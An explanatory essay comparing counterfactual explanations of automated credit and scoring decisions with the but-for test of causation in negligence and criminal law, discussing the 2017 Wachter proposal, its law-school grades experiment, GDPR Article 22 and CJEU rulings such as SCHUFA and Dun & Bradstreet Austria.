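# Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions and the but-for test of legal causation

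## What a counterfactual explanation says and what the but-for test asks

A counterfactual explanation states that an automated decision would have been different if certain input values had been different. Banks, insurers, employers and public authorities use software to sort applicants, and such an explanation gives a rejected applicant short, usable information without describing how the software works. The but-for test is much older and belongs to the law of liability. Under it, conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without that conduct. Both have the form "if this had been different, that would have been different", so it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to the other. Sometimes an answer to one does answer the other, depending on what "this" refers to.

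### One refused loan

The usual example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A lender turns down an applicant and explains that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. One can ask at least three different "what if" questions about that refusal.

Anyone with access to the lender's system can find out what it would have decided on a different recorded income by entering £45,000, leaving the rest of the applicant's record as it was, and running the application again. Wachter and colleagues include this condition in their definition, in which the variables in question take new values "and all other variables had remained constant". In symbols, a model *f* with internal settings *w* turns her record *x* into a decision *f<sub>w</sub>(x)*, and the explanation gives some nearby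 record *x′* for which *f<sub>w</sub>(x′)* is an approval. This is an input counterfactual, because the model stays fixed and only the values fed to it change. A person can state one without knowing how the world works. To adapt an example from the article, if a man trusts his neighbour only because she is a Capricorn, it is true that he would not trust her if he thought she was a Leo, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

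If she had really earned £45,000, something else in her life would have been different too. Suppose the lender's model also counts the months an applicant has spent in her present job, and she could have reached £45,000 only by changing employers last spring. Her record would then show the higher income but only a few months in the job instead of six years, and the model might well refuse her again. This is a world counterfactual, in which a fact in the person's life changes and somebody works out its effects on the other facts before anything reaches the model. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest calculating a change of income together with a change of career, so that the result describes a realistic possibility. But that requires knowledge of how careers and incomes are related, which the lender's model need not contain.

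What would have happened if the lender had acted lawfully depends on what it did wrong. If a clerk miscopied the applicant's payslip and she actually earned £45,000, lawful conduct means a correct record, and running the application again with the correct figure shows what the lender would have decided. The input counterfactual and the legal question then have the same answer. But if the lender built its model from old files that it knew to be full of errors, a careful lender would have ended up with another model, *f<sub>v</sub>*, or used a loan officer instead of a model. The sentence about £45,000 is still true of *f<sub>w</sub>*, but it doesn't help establish what *f<sub>v</sub>* would have done with an applicant earning £30,000. Liability depends on the conduct counterfactual, in which lawful conduct replaces the defendant's wrongful act or omission and the model itself may change as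 a result.

The distance between *f<sub>w</sub>* and *f<sub>v</sub>* is hard to judge by eye when the model is learned, meaning that its decision rule has parameters that a computer fitted to data, not ones a programmer wrote by hand. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs on past cases are as close as possible to the known answers. Because each connection between units has its own weight, even a small network has many parameters. One that Wachter and colleagues trained on three inputs has 941, and the largest models have many billions. There can also be many inputs, since every pixel, word or bank transaction can count as one (a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 numbers).

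### The elements of a negligence claim

Negligence is the branch of civil law under which people claim compensation for harm caused by carelessness. A claimant has to establish a duty of care (the law required the defendant to be careful towards people in her position), a breach of that duty, factual cause, proximate cause, and damage of a kind that the law recognises. In the loan case, the applicant would have to point to a loss beyond the refusal itself, such as the extra cost of a loan elsewhere. Even then, courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss.

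Lawyers divide the subject in different ways. The UK Supreme Court's *Khan v Meadows* (2021) sets out six questions for a judge to consider in order. Donal Nolan and James Plunkett, in *Keeping Negligence Simple*, thought this scheme "somewhat esoteric" and likely to complicate ordinary cases. The split between factual and proximate cause is more settled, at least in English-speaking countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as the conventional view in civil and criminal law.

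Courts normally use the but-for test for factual cause, and the most important detail is what they remove from the facts. Another encyclopedia entry with the same title, *Causation in the Law*, on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner, gives the example of a motorist who injures someone while driving negligently. In many legal systems, the claim can succeed only if she caused the injury *by* her negligence, not just while being negligent. So if she was driving at 50 in a 30 zone, courts compare her with the same driver on the same road doing 30, not with an empty road. Similarly, they would compare careless lending with careful lending, not with no lending.

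The claimant must prove factual cause on the balance of probabilities, according to *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development in the law*, a note by the law firm CMS. This means she must show that she would more likely than not have escaped the harm if the defendant had behaved properly.

### Barnett: the patient sent home

English lawyers usually learn the but-for test from *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, a 1968 High Court case. Three night-watchmen began to vomit after drinking tea that, unknown to them, contained arsenic. They went to the hospital's casualty department at about eight in the morning on 1 January 1966 (Wiss-Carline, 2026). The nurse telephoned the casualty officer, who was unwell himself. He told her, without seeing the men, to send them home to their own doctors, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's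 summary of the case. One of them, Mr Barnett, died of the poison, and his widow sued.

Mrs Barnett established that the hospital owed a duty, since the department was open and the men had presented themselves there, and that it breached that duty, since the casualty officer should have examined her husband. The judge then had to imagine the same morning with only that failure corrected. Mr Barnett would still have had arsenic in his body, and examination, admission, diagnosis and treatment would each still have taken their usual time. On the evidence, there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time, and the judge concluded that he would have died anyway, about five hours after admission. The claim failed, although the hospital had plainly been at fault.

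A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the result. Under the but-for test, a court considers one particular change, the removal of the breach, and asks whether it would have reversed the result. In Mr Barnett's case, the judge asked only whether he would have survived without the hospital's breach. An antidote at eight o'clock might have saved him, and drinking different tea would have. Both are true counterfactuals about his death, but neither bears on the claim because the hospital's duty did not extend to either.

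The same exercise had the opposite result in the UK Supreme Court's *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). A receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within thirty minutes. He left after nineteen minutes, collapsed at home, reached surgery late and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that with the right information he would have stayed, collapsed inside the hospital and made a nearly full recovery. That finding is partly about medicine and partly about what a particular man would have done if he had been told something different, a kind of fact that cannot be established by rerunning a computer program.

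The but-for test is known to fail when a harm has more causes than it needed, because removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, concludes that because courts choose a different test in such cases, even "factual" cause is partly a matter of law.

### What the criminal law adds

A result offence is a crime whose definition includes an outcome, such as a death. The prosecution must prove that the defendant's conduct caused the outcome and that the defendant had whatever degree of fault the offence requires. In English law, the offence closest to a negligence claim is gross negligence manslaughter. The Court of Appeal said in *Xiao v Rex* (2026) that negligence in this offence "mirrors" the civil kind, with one exception concerning victims who were themselves engaged in crime. Besides duty, breach and causation, the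 prosecution must prove that there was a serious and obvious risk of death at the time of the breach, that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen that risk, and that the breach was bad enough to count as gross.

The standard of proof is also higher. The jury must be sure, or in the older phrase satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, of everything the prosecution has to prove, including but-for causation. *R v Broughton* (2020), described in detail in Storey's *Causing Death by Failing to Seek Medical Help* (2021), is a natural comparison with Barnett. Ceon Broughton gave a young woman a psychedelic drug at a music festival and stayed with her in nearby woods for hours while her condition worsened, about 400 metres from the medical tent. The prosecution's expert put her chance of survival at 90 per cent if help had come by ten past nine that evening. A jury convicted Broughton, but the Court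 of Appeal quashed the conviction because the other 10 per cent left a realistic possibility that she would have died even with treatment. Hancox, in *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, quotes the court's comparison with an operation that carries a 10 per cent risk of death, where the patient's chances are very good but "none could be sure".

In a civil court, the same 90 per cent would have been more than enough to prove factual cause. The same counterfactual, based on the same evidence, can therefore be enough for compensation but not for a conviction.

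Storey thinks the court's test was too strict. Under an 1882 authority, the question was whether the neglect had shortened the victim's life. He argues that asking whether treatment *would have saved* her invites the defence to speculate about everything that might have gone wrong on the way to hospital. He has a point in cases where treatment would have given the victim a few more days. But saying that neglect shortened a life also involves comparing it with the longer life that proper care would have allowed, and a jury would need to be sure that the victim would have lived longer with that care.

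### Proximate cause

On its own, the but-for test would make people liable for far too much. Lord Bingham, dissenting in the House of Lords' *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), gave the example of a traveller whose luggage is lost through someone's negligence, so he has to postpone his passage to New York and sails on the *Titanic*. He would not have been on board but for the mistake, yet the negligent party would not be held liable for the harm he suffers when the ship sinks. A further legal test, proximate cause (called legal causation or remoteness in some systems), limits liability to harms within the scope of the risk.

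*Khan v Meadows* is a real case with the same structure. A woman asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor negligently led her to believe that she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and, independently, with autism. With correct advice she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy, so the but-for test was met for both conditions. The extra costs came to about £1.4 million for the haemophilia and £7.6 million for the autism. The UK Supreme Court held the doctor liable for the haemophilia alone, because the risk of haemophilia was what made the advice negligent. As a check, the judges used another counterfactual and supposed that the advice had been true. The boy would then still have had autism, but not haemophilia.

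Foreseeability is part of the same idea. Nolan and Plunkett point out that if no reasonable person could have foreseen a kind of harm, the risk of that harm cannot have been what made the conduct careless.

Proximate cause can also fail because another person's act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that act must generally be voluntary, independent of the defendant and highly culpable, which usually means intentional. Ordinary carelessness does not break the chain of causation. In *Regina v A*, a 2020 criminal case, a truck driver fell asleep and hit the defendant's parked car, killing a passenger. The Court of Appeal said that the jury need not be sure that anyone could have foreseen that precise event. It was reasonably foreseeable that some vehicle might leave the carriageway and hit the car.

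### Article 22 of the GDPR

Negligence law gives the refused borrower no general right to learn why the lender turned her down. In the European Union, she must rely instead on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. The GDPR calls the body that decides how and why to process personal data the "controller", and the person the data concern the "data subject". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out the relevant provisions in full.

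Article 22(1) in effect prohibits a controller from subjecting a person to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22(2) allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if she has explicitly consented. Even then, Article 22(4) bars decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health data, unless further conditions are met.

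Where the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires suitable safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Recital 71, in the preamble, adds an explanation to these safeguards, but the binding duties to inform are in Articles 13 to 15. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the information without being asked, and Article 15 lets the data subject request it. All three cover "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union now interprets this wording in Article 15 as giving a right to an explanation.

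## The 2017 proposal and its law-school grades example

Wachter and colleagues wrote their article before the GDPR applied. They thought it contained no binding right to an explanation, though lawyers were divided on this. They saw three other obstacles to making controllers reveal how their models work. Any such right would cover only fully automated decisions with serious effects. Explaining a complicated model to a layperson is hard, and even a successful explanation may be of little use to her. Controllers also want to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, and to stop applicants from gaming the system.

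They get round these obstacles by asking why a refused applicant wants an explanation. She may want to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what she could change for a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires her to know how the model works inside. They therefore propose that controllers give counterfactual explanations to anyone who asks, whether or not the decision was favourable and whether or not a human took part in it.

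The definition comes from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that another fact, *q*, explains someone's belief in *p* when she would stop believing *p* if *q* were false. In a counterfactual explanation, the model's score replaces the belief, and the values in a person's record replace *q*.

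Many altered records fit that definition. If an income of £45,000 would have got the loan, an income of £450,000 presumably would have too. The article adds that an ideal explanation changes the record as little as possible, which requires a way to measure the size of a change.

### How the search works

Training a model and explaining one of its decisions are similar calculations. In training, the computer holds the past records fixed and adjusts the weights *w*. To find a counterfactual, it holds *w* fixed and adjusts the record. Given the real record *x* and a wanted result *y′*, it looks for the record *x′* that minimises

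*λ*(*f<sub>w</sub>*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is a penalty for missing the wanted result, and the second is the distance from the real record. The number *λ* sets how much a miss matters. Take a model with a single input that it simply returns as its output, a real value of 0, a target of 1, and distance measured as the plain difference. With *λ* at 1, the minimum is at 0.5, only halfway to the target. With *λ* at 5 it is at 0.9, and with *λ* at 50 it is at 0.99. The program keeps raising *λ* and solving again until the result is close enough. Because a search can get stuck in a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best answer; the others can serve as alternative explanations. (On photographs, nearly the same search produces the altered images that computer scientists call adversarial perturbations.)

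The distance function *d* has to compare unlike things, such as pounds and months. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |*x*<sub>k</sub> − *x′*<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

The MAD for income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income in the data. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and 20 months for time in a job, a rise of £15,000 counts as 1.5 and ten more months count as 0.5.

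The formula adds up absolute differences rather than squared ones because this tends to produce an explanation that names only one or two inputs, which a person can follow. Squaring makes one large change add much more to the total than several small ones, so the search spreads the change over all the inputs. With absolute differences, each extra unit of change in an input adds the same amount as the last, so the search tends to put the whole change into the input that moves the score most relative to what it adds to the total.

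### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tried this on data about American law students. Their model predicts a student's average grade in the first year from three inputs: grade-point average (GPA) before law school, score in the entrance exam (LSAT), and race, with 0 for white and 1 for black. Other researchers use the same data to study fairness, because models trained on it tend to be biased against black students. The network has two hidden layers, meaning rows of units between the inputs and the output, with 20 units in each. It is the small network mentioned earlier, with 941 weights according to the article. (By the usual count a network of that shape has 521, and 941 would fit three hidden layers. Either is too many to go through with a student.)

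A predicted grade of 0 is the average. For each of five students, the 2017 paper describes what would have to change for the prediction to be 0. Students 1 and 2 had above-average predictions, so the changes described for them would lower their predicted grades.

At first the search treated race as an ordinary number, and its answers included race values of 0.3 and −1.0. The authors then ran it twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and reported that they kept the closer result. The table shows their results for three distance functions. Each cell gives GPA, LSAT and race.

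| Student and predicted grade | Real record | Squared distance | Squared distance, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute distance, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.17) | 3.1, 39.0, white | 1.5, 38.4, white | 3.0, 34.0, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 2 (0.54) | 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.5, 33.1, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| 3 (−0.77) | 3.3, 28.0, black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
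| 4 (−0.83) | 2.4, 28.5, black | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5 (−0.57) | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.9, 34.1, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

Student 5 gets three very different answers from the same model, solely because the distance function changes. With plain squared distance, the closest change is a GPA of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4, and about two more points on the LSAT. The GPA changes so much because a point of GPA counts the same as a point of LSAT, although GPAs vary far less. Adjusting for the spread of each input gives a GPA of 2.9 and an LSAT of 34.1. With the authors' preferred distance, the GPA stays the same and the LSAT rises to 34.9.

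Student 5's final explanation is that the predicted grade would be average if the student's LSAT score were 34.9. Student 3's is that the predicted grade would be average if the student's LSAT score were 33.5 and the student were white.

Race changes for both black students because they are below average and the model predicts higher grades for white students with the same marks. Changing their race to white closes part of the gap, so the LSAT has to close only the rest. Student 5 is also below average but is white, so changing race would widen the gap. Students 1 and 2 need a lower prediction, and recording them as black would lower it, yet they stay white. This ought to mean that lowering the LSAT or GPA counted as a smaller change than switching race. For student 2, that is hard to reconcile with the article's own numbers. When race could still take any value, plain squared distance brought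 this student to the average with a race of 0.9 and hardly any other change, so a full switch to black should have been a much smaller change than a GPA of −1.6.

Whatever the reason, race clearly affects student 2's prediction, and the final explanation is about the LSAT alone. Wachter and colleagues warn about this in general terms. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. If it leaves race alone, that is no evidence that race was irrelevant. (Whether race was then a but-for cause in the legal sense is a question for discrimination law.)

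All five final answers describe a white student, so they give only the LSAT scores that white students would need for an average prediction. These scores range from 32.4 for the highest GPA, 3.7, to 35.8 for the lowest, 2.4. A black student could not tell from them what score she would need.

The formula can also fail for race, which is a yes-or-no input. It divides by each input's MAD, which is zero for a yes-or-no input if more than half the people in the data share one value. Someone then has to set the size of a change in race by hand.

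### Errors in a file and advice about a life

The search takes no account of how the inputs affect one another. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they use no causal model and make the "naive" assumption that variables are independent. In a second experiment, they trained a similar network to predict the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage. One woman was told that her risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3 and everything else, including her glucose, stayed the same. That combination might not be biologically possible for her. Wachter and colleagues reply that an accurate causal model of how pregnancies, age and body mass index are related would be extremely hard to build and to explain to a patient, and that a person looking for mistakes in her data doesn't need one.

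When correcting a mistake, it makes sense to change one field and leave the rest alone, because errors in different fields are usually separate accidents. If a clerk enters an applicant's income as £30,000 instead of £45,000, the slip doesn't alter the number of months she has spent in her job.

The distance function also suits this purpose. Suppose the errors in each field follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and makes the probability of an error of size *e* proportional to exp(−|*e*|/*b*). The probabilities of independent errors multiply, so the exponents add up, and the most probable set of errors is the one with the smallest Σ|*e*<sub>k</sub>|/*b*<sub>k</sub>. This is the article's distance function with *b* in place of the MAD, so the closest counterfactual is also the most likely set of mistakes that could explain the refusal. The match is imperfect because the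 MAD measures how much people differ from each other, which has little to do with the size of clerical errors.

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the controller does not have to tell them which data mattered, and there may be tens of thousands of items to check. With an explanation about income, the applicant at least knows where to look first. In Colorado, by contrast, banks must from 1 January 2027 show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

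Independence is a much worse assumption for advice, because whatever a person does to change one entry in her record may change others too. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine a lender that looks only at income and length of employment. An applicant who changes employers to reach the stated income may fail again because her length of employment starts over, as in the earlier loan example. If she waits for a pay rise instead, both figures go up, and she may qualify at a lower income than the explanation stated. If the explanation leaves out length of employment, she may not know that it counts.

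Barocas and colleagues find other assumptions that are easy to miss. On one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count the same as a year in a job, while on a competitor's it might take $10,000, so the same applicant could get different advice from each. Neither figure reflects how hard she would find it to earn more or to wait. Staying in a job to improve a credit score would be a mistake for someone about to move to one with better health insurance. Lenders also retrain their models, so advice can go out of date while the applicant is following it. A model may also score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant who stays too long ends up worse off. Finally, a lender must choose which interest rate its explanation is about, and may choose the one that makes it the most money.

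Wachter and colleagues recommend giving each person several different explanations. This would help in advising people, but Barocas and colleagues point out that enough explanations would let outsiders reconstruct the model, which lenders want to avoid. Wachter and colleagues also suggest that a controller could agree by contract to grant the better result if the person meets the stated terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a claim that the law should treat explanations as promises, which is stronger than the article's wording. A lender that made such a promise and broke it would be liable for breach of contract, and the applicant would not have to prove negligence.

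### Principal reasons in US credit law

American lenders already have to explain refusals, under a rule much older than the 2017 proposal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific "principal reason(s)" for a refusal (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, a federal regulator). They can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too long or too short. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on applying these rules to complex algorithms, according to its list of *Withdrawn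 Guidance*, but the regulation remains.

The interpretation describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants, and then report the largest shortfalls. As Barocas and colleagues note, neither method involves looking for the change that would have turned the refusal into an approval.

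Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 96. She gets 10 points for credit history, where people who just pass average 30, and 18 for length of employment, where they average 20. She makes up most of the difference elsewhere. Her credit history is the principal reason for her refusal, but if one more year in her job is worth four points, the closest counterfactual may mention her employment but not her credit history.

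Now suppose the lender carelessly mixed up her credit history with a stranger's, and that her own is worth 30 points. With the right history she would have scored 116 and got the loan, so the mix-up is a but-for cause of the refusal. A notice giving the principal reason would direct her to the mix-up, whereas an equally accurate explanation about her employment would direct her away from it.

Barocas and colleagues worry about the same effect when the hidden factor is one a person can't change. A method that looks for the easiest change may conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and leave people thinking the outcome was within their control. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, thinks explanations matter to people mainly as evidence of whether a past decision was fair. He wants two kinds of counterfactual: changes within the person's control that would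 have helped her, and changes to irrelevant attributes that would have made no difference. Wachter and colleagues' search can't supply the second kind, because it finds only changes that alter the result.

### Causes of an output and causes of a harm

Despite these objections, counterfactual explanations do have a connection to causes. On an influential account associated with Judea Pearl and James Woodward, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first, with other things held fixed, would change the second. Entering £45,000 and leaving the rest of the record alone is such an intervention on the model's input. If the result changes only when two inputs change together, the two are jointly a cause. A correct counterfactual explanation therefore always identifies at least one real cause of the model's output. The relation between careers and incomes doesn't matter here, because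 the question is only how the model responds.

The explanation need not identify all the causes, because the search returns only the closest changes. A lender that wanted to keep race out of its explanations could choose a distance function that assigns a very large distance to any change of race. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactual explanations into necessary and sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one local kind of sufficient reason.

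Wachter and colleagues offer the applicant grounds to contest a decision under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, such as inaccurate or incomplete data about her finances. They don't claim that a cause of the output is a cause of harm in law, or propose to replace the legal test. They accept that if a human decides the contested case afresh and ignores the algorithm, the explanation will have no practical effect on the new decision. They also say that controllers must either compute explanations at the time of each decision or keep a record of the model as it was then. Without that record, nobody could later establish even what the old model would have done with a different income.

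In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) connect explanation with liability more directly. They were a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, most of them at Harvard. In their view, society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, there is reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error would be useful. In law, that knowledge is normally used to assign blame and compensate the injured person. They want an explanation to show, among other things, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. The answer should also hold for similar cases, so that if a lender says it refused an applicant because of her income, she can reasonably expect the loan once her income rises.

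Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a lender that may have used race improperly. An investigator changes only the race in the application and runs it again. If this shows that race played an improper role, they consider that finding a legally sufficient explanation and leave it to the company to find out whether the training data or the algorithm was at fault. A negligence claim must also identify which was at fault, because careless data collection and careless design are different breaches, and each calls for a comparison with a different lawful model.

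They also discuss strict liability, under which a defendant has to pay for an injury even without proof of carelessness. A manufacturer's reasons for choosing a poor design are then irrelevant and need no explanation, but the injured person still has to prove that the product caused the injury.

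## The refused phone contract: Dun & Bradstreet Austria before the EU Court of Justice

A case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month ended the argument over whether the GDPR contains a binding right to an explanation. A mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend the contract with a customer identified only as CK, because an automated assessment by a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D & B) rated her as not creditworthy enough.

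CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D & B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D & B challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in it. The Federal Administrative Court did not think this was enough for her to understand the result. That decision became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused because it thought D & B had already told CK enough, although the company had given her no more information since losing.

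CK challenged the council's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the Vienna court noticed that the information D & B had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment used to refuse her the phone contract had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The "equal weighting" may therefore have belonged to a calculation that played no part in that refusal. A counterfactual explanation based on the disclosed score could have been correct about that score without helping her understand why she was refused the contract.

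The Vienna court asked an expert what D & B would have to disclose. The expert's answer included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check this information, D & B would also have to provide other people's scores, calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. These disclosures would have exposed other people's data as well as the formula, and the court referred the problem to the CJEU.

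### SCHUFA and the company that only supplies a score

The CJEU put CK's case on hold while it decided a similar one from Germany, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A woman had failed to get a loan after a lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a "decision", and credit agencies maintained that they didn't make any. SCHUFA said that its business customers made the decisions about contracts.

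The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Article 22(1) also requires significant effects, and the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that an agency's score is itself an Article 22 decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

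The judges also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank were treated as making a decision. The agency would then owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it doesn't know how the agency works out its scores. The ruling also means that when a score counts as a decision, the agency may not produce it unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies.

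### What D & B had to explain

The remaining question was how much an agency has to explain. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the data subject to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU began by comparing translations of this phrase. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to something closer to significant information. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

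The judges then considered why the data subject needs this information. The right to contest an automated decision is hard to use without knowing the reasons for the decision. They used recital 71, which mentions an explanation, to interpret the binding Article 15(1)(h), and held in paragraph 57 that the article gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

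They took the phrase from the opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the CJEU rules. He also thought that the person must be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the criteria and the result. The CJEU did not repeat those words. In any case, they concern what caused the score, but a person who wants compensation has to prove what caused her loss.

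A controller cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The Court thereby rejected much of the Vienna expert's list. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how, however complicated the model is. If the Vienna court found that the result D & B had given CK differed from the "actual" profiling, D & B would also have to explain the difference. If D & B believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it had to submit the information to the authority or the court, which would weigh the interests. Austrian law could not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret was at stake.

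In paragraph 62 the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it clear enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. However, the suggestion only permits this approach, and it was made to a national court dealing with one kind of profiling. It does not oblige controllers to explain decisions this way, or settle which data to vary or by how much. It concerns the duty to inform under Article 15(1)(h), so it has no direct bearing on how anyone proves a claim for damages.

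The outcome was mixed for Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. In a 2017 article with Luciano Floridi, which Richard de la Tour cites in his footnotes, they argued that the GDPR contains no right to explanation. The CJEU has now held that it does. But the judges thought that a type of explanation very like the one Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell that same year might be enough.

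The Vienna court then had to decide exactly what CK should receive. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial services that an explanation must deal with the individual's own case and that general remarks about scoring would probably not be enough (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It mentioned showing the effect of varying the data as one option. In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the EU court's ruling to another person's complaint (PPC Land, *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, 2025). The agency in that case had denied making automated decisions at all. The scores it had passed to other companies, which indicated "very good creditworthiness", emerged only during the proceedings.

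### An order to recalculate the score

A German regional court soon applied paragraph 62. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerned a woman who had applied for small consumer loans, typically of €2,500 or €3,000, from several banks, all of which refused her. The court ordered the credit agency to list the data behind each score it had sent out and to state, for each item, what the score would have been without it.

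An invented score shows what such an answer would contain. An agency starts everyone at 60 points. It adds 15 for a contract paid on time for five years, and subtracts 5 for a recent change of address and 30 for an unpaid debt. A customer with all three scores 40, and her phone operator requires 60. The agency would have to tell her that she would have scored 70 without the debt, 45 without the change of address, and 25 without the paid contract. Only the score without the debt meets the operator's threshold.

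Unlike the 2017 proposal, this method involves no search for the closest change, so the agency can't steer the customer towards a convenient one by its choice of distance function. But the agency only deletes data and doesn't try other values. Deletion makes sense for a debt but is much less informative for something like income, because a person wants to know the effect of a higher income, and the model may treat an empty field as a special case.

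If the agency deducts 30 points once, however many debts there are, a customer with two debts would learn that deleting either one changes nothing. The judges anticipated this and ordered the agency to group similar items that have no effect on their own and to give the score without the whole group. That works for two debts, but an unpaid debt and an insolvency might count as different kinds of data. If removing either one alone left the score unchanged, both could look harmless.

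The Bayreuth court considered this better than a formula, which the woman would not understand but which might interest the agency's competitors. It also hoped she could use the figures to avoid whatever was lowering her score. Used that way, the figures are advice about her future and have the difficulties described earlier, because deleting an entry from a file does not show what else would change if she changed her life.

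### What a claim for compensation requires

Explanations can also help people claim compensation for past harm. In paragraph 54 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU said that a person needs access to her data to exercise several other rights, including the right to compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR grants compensation for material or non-material damage resulting from an infringement of the regulation. Material damage is financial loss, such as the extra cost of a more expensive contract, while non-material damage includes distress.

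The CJEU's case law requires three things for such a claim: an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. The Danish Supreme Court restated these conditions in a case, summarised in ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), about a stolen laptop with data on about 20,000 residents of a local authority. A person given an unlawful score therefore can't get compensation unless she shows that it caused her damage. Under Article 82(3), a controller can also escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

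The most recent ruling on the causal link came in March 2026. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and thirteen days later asked for access to his data. The CJEU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) that a company may refuse such a request as abusive if the person's sole purpose is to claim compensation afterwards for an alleged infringement. That ground for refusal would not apply to a genuine customer who asks why she was turned down and later sues over it, because she also wanted the explanation.

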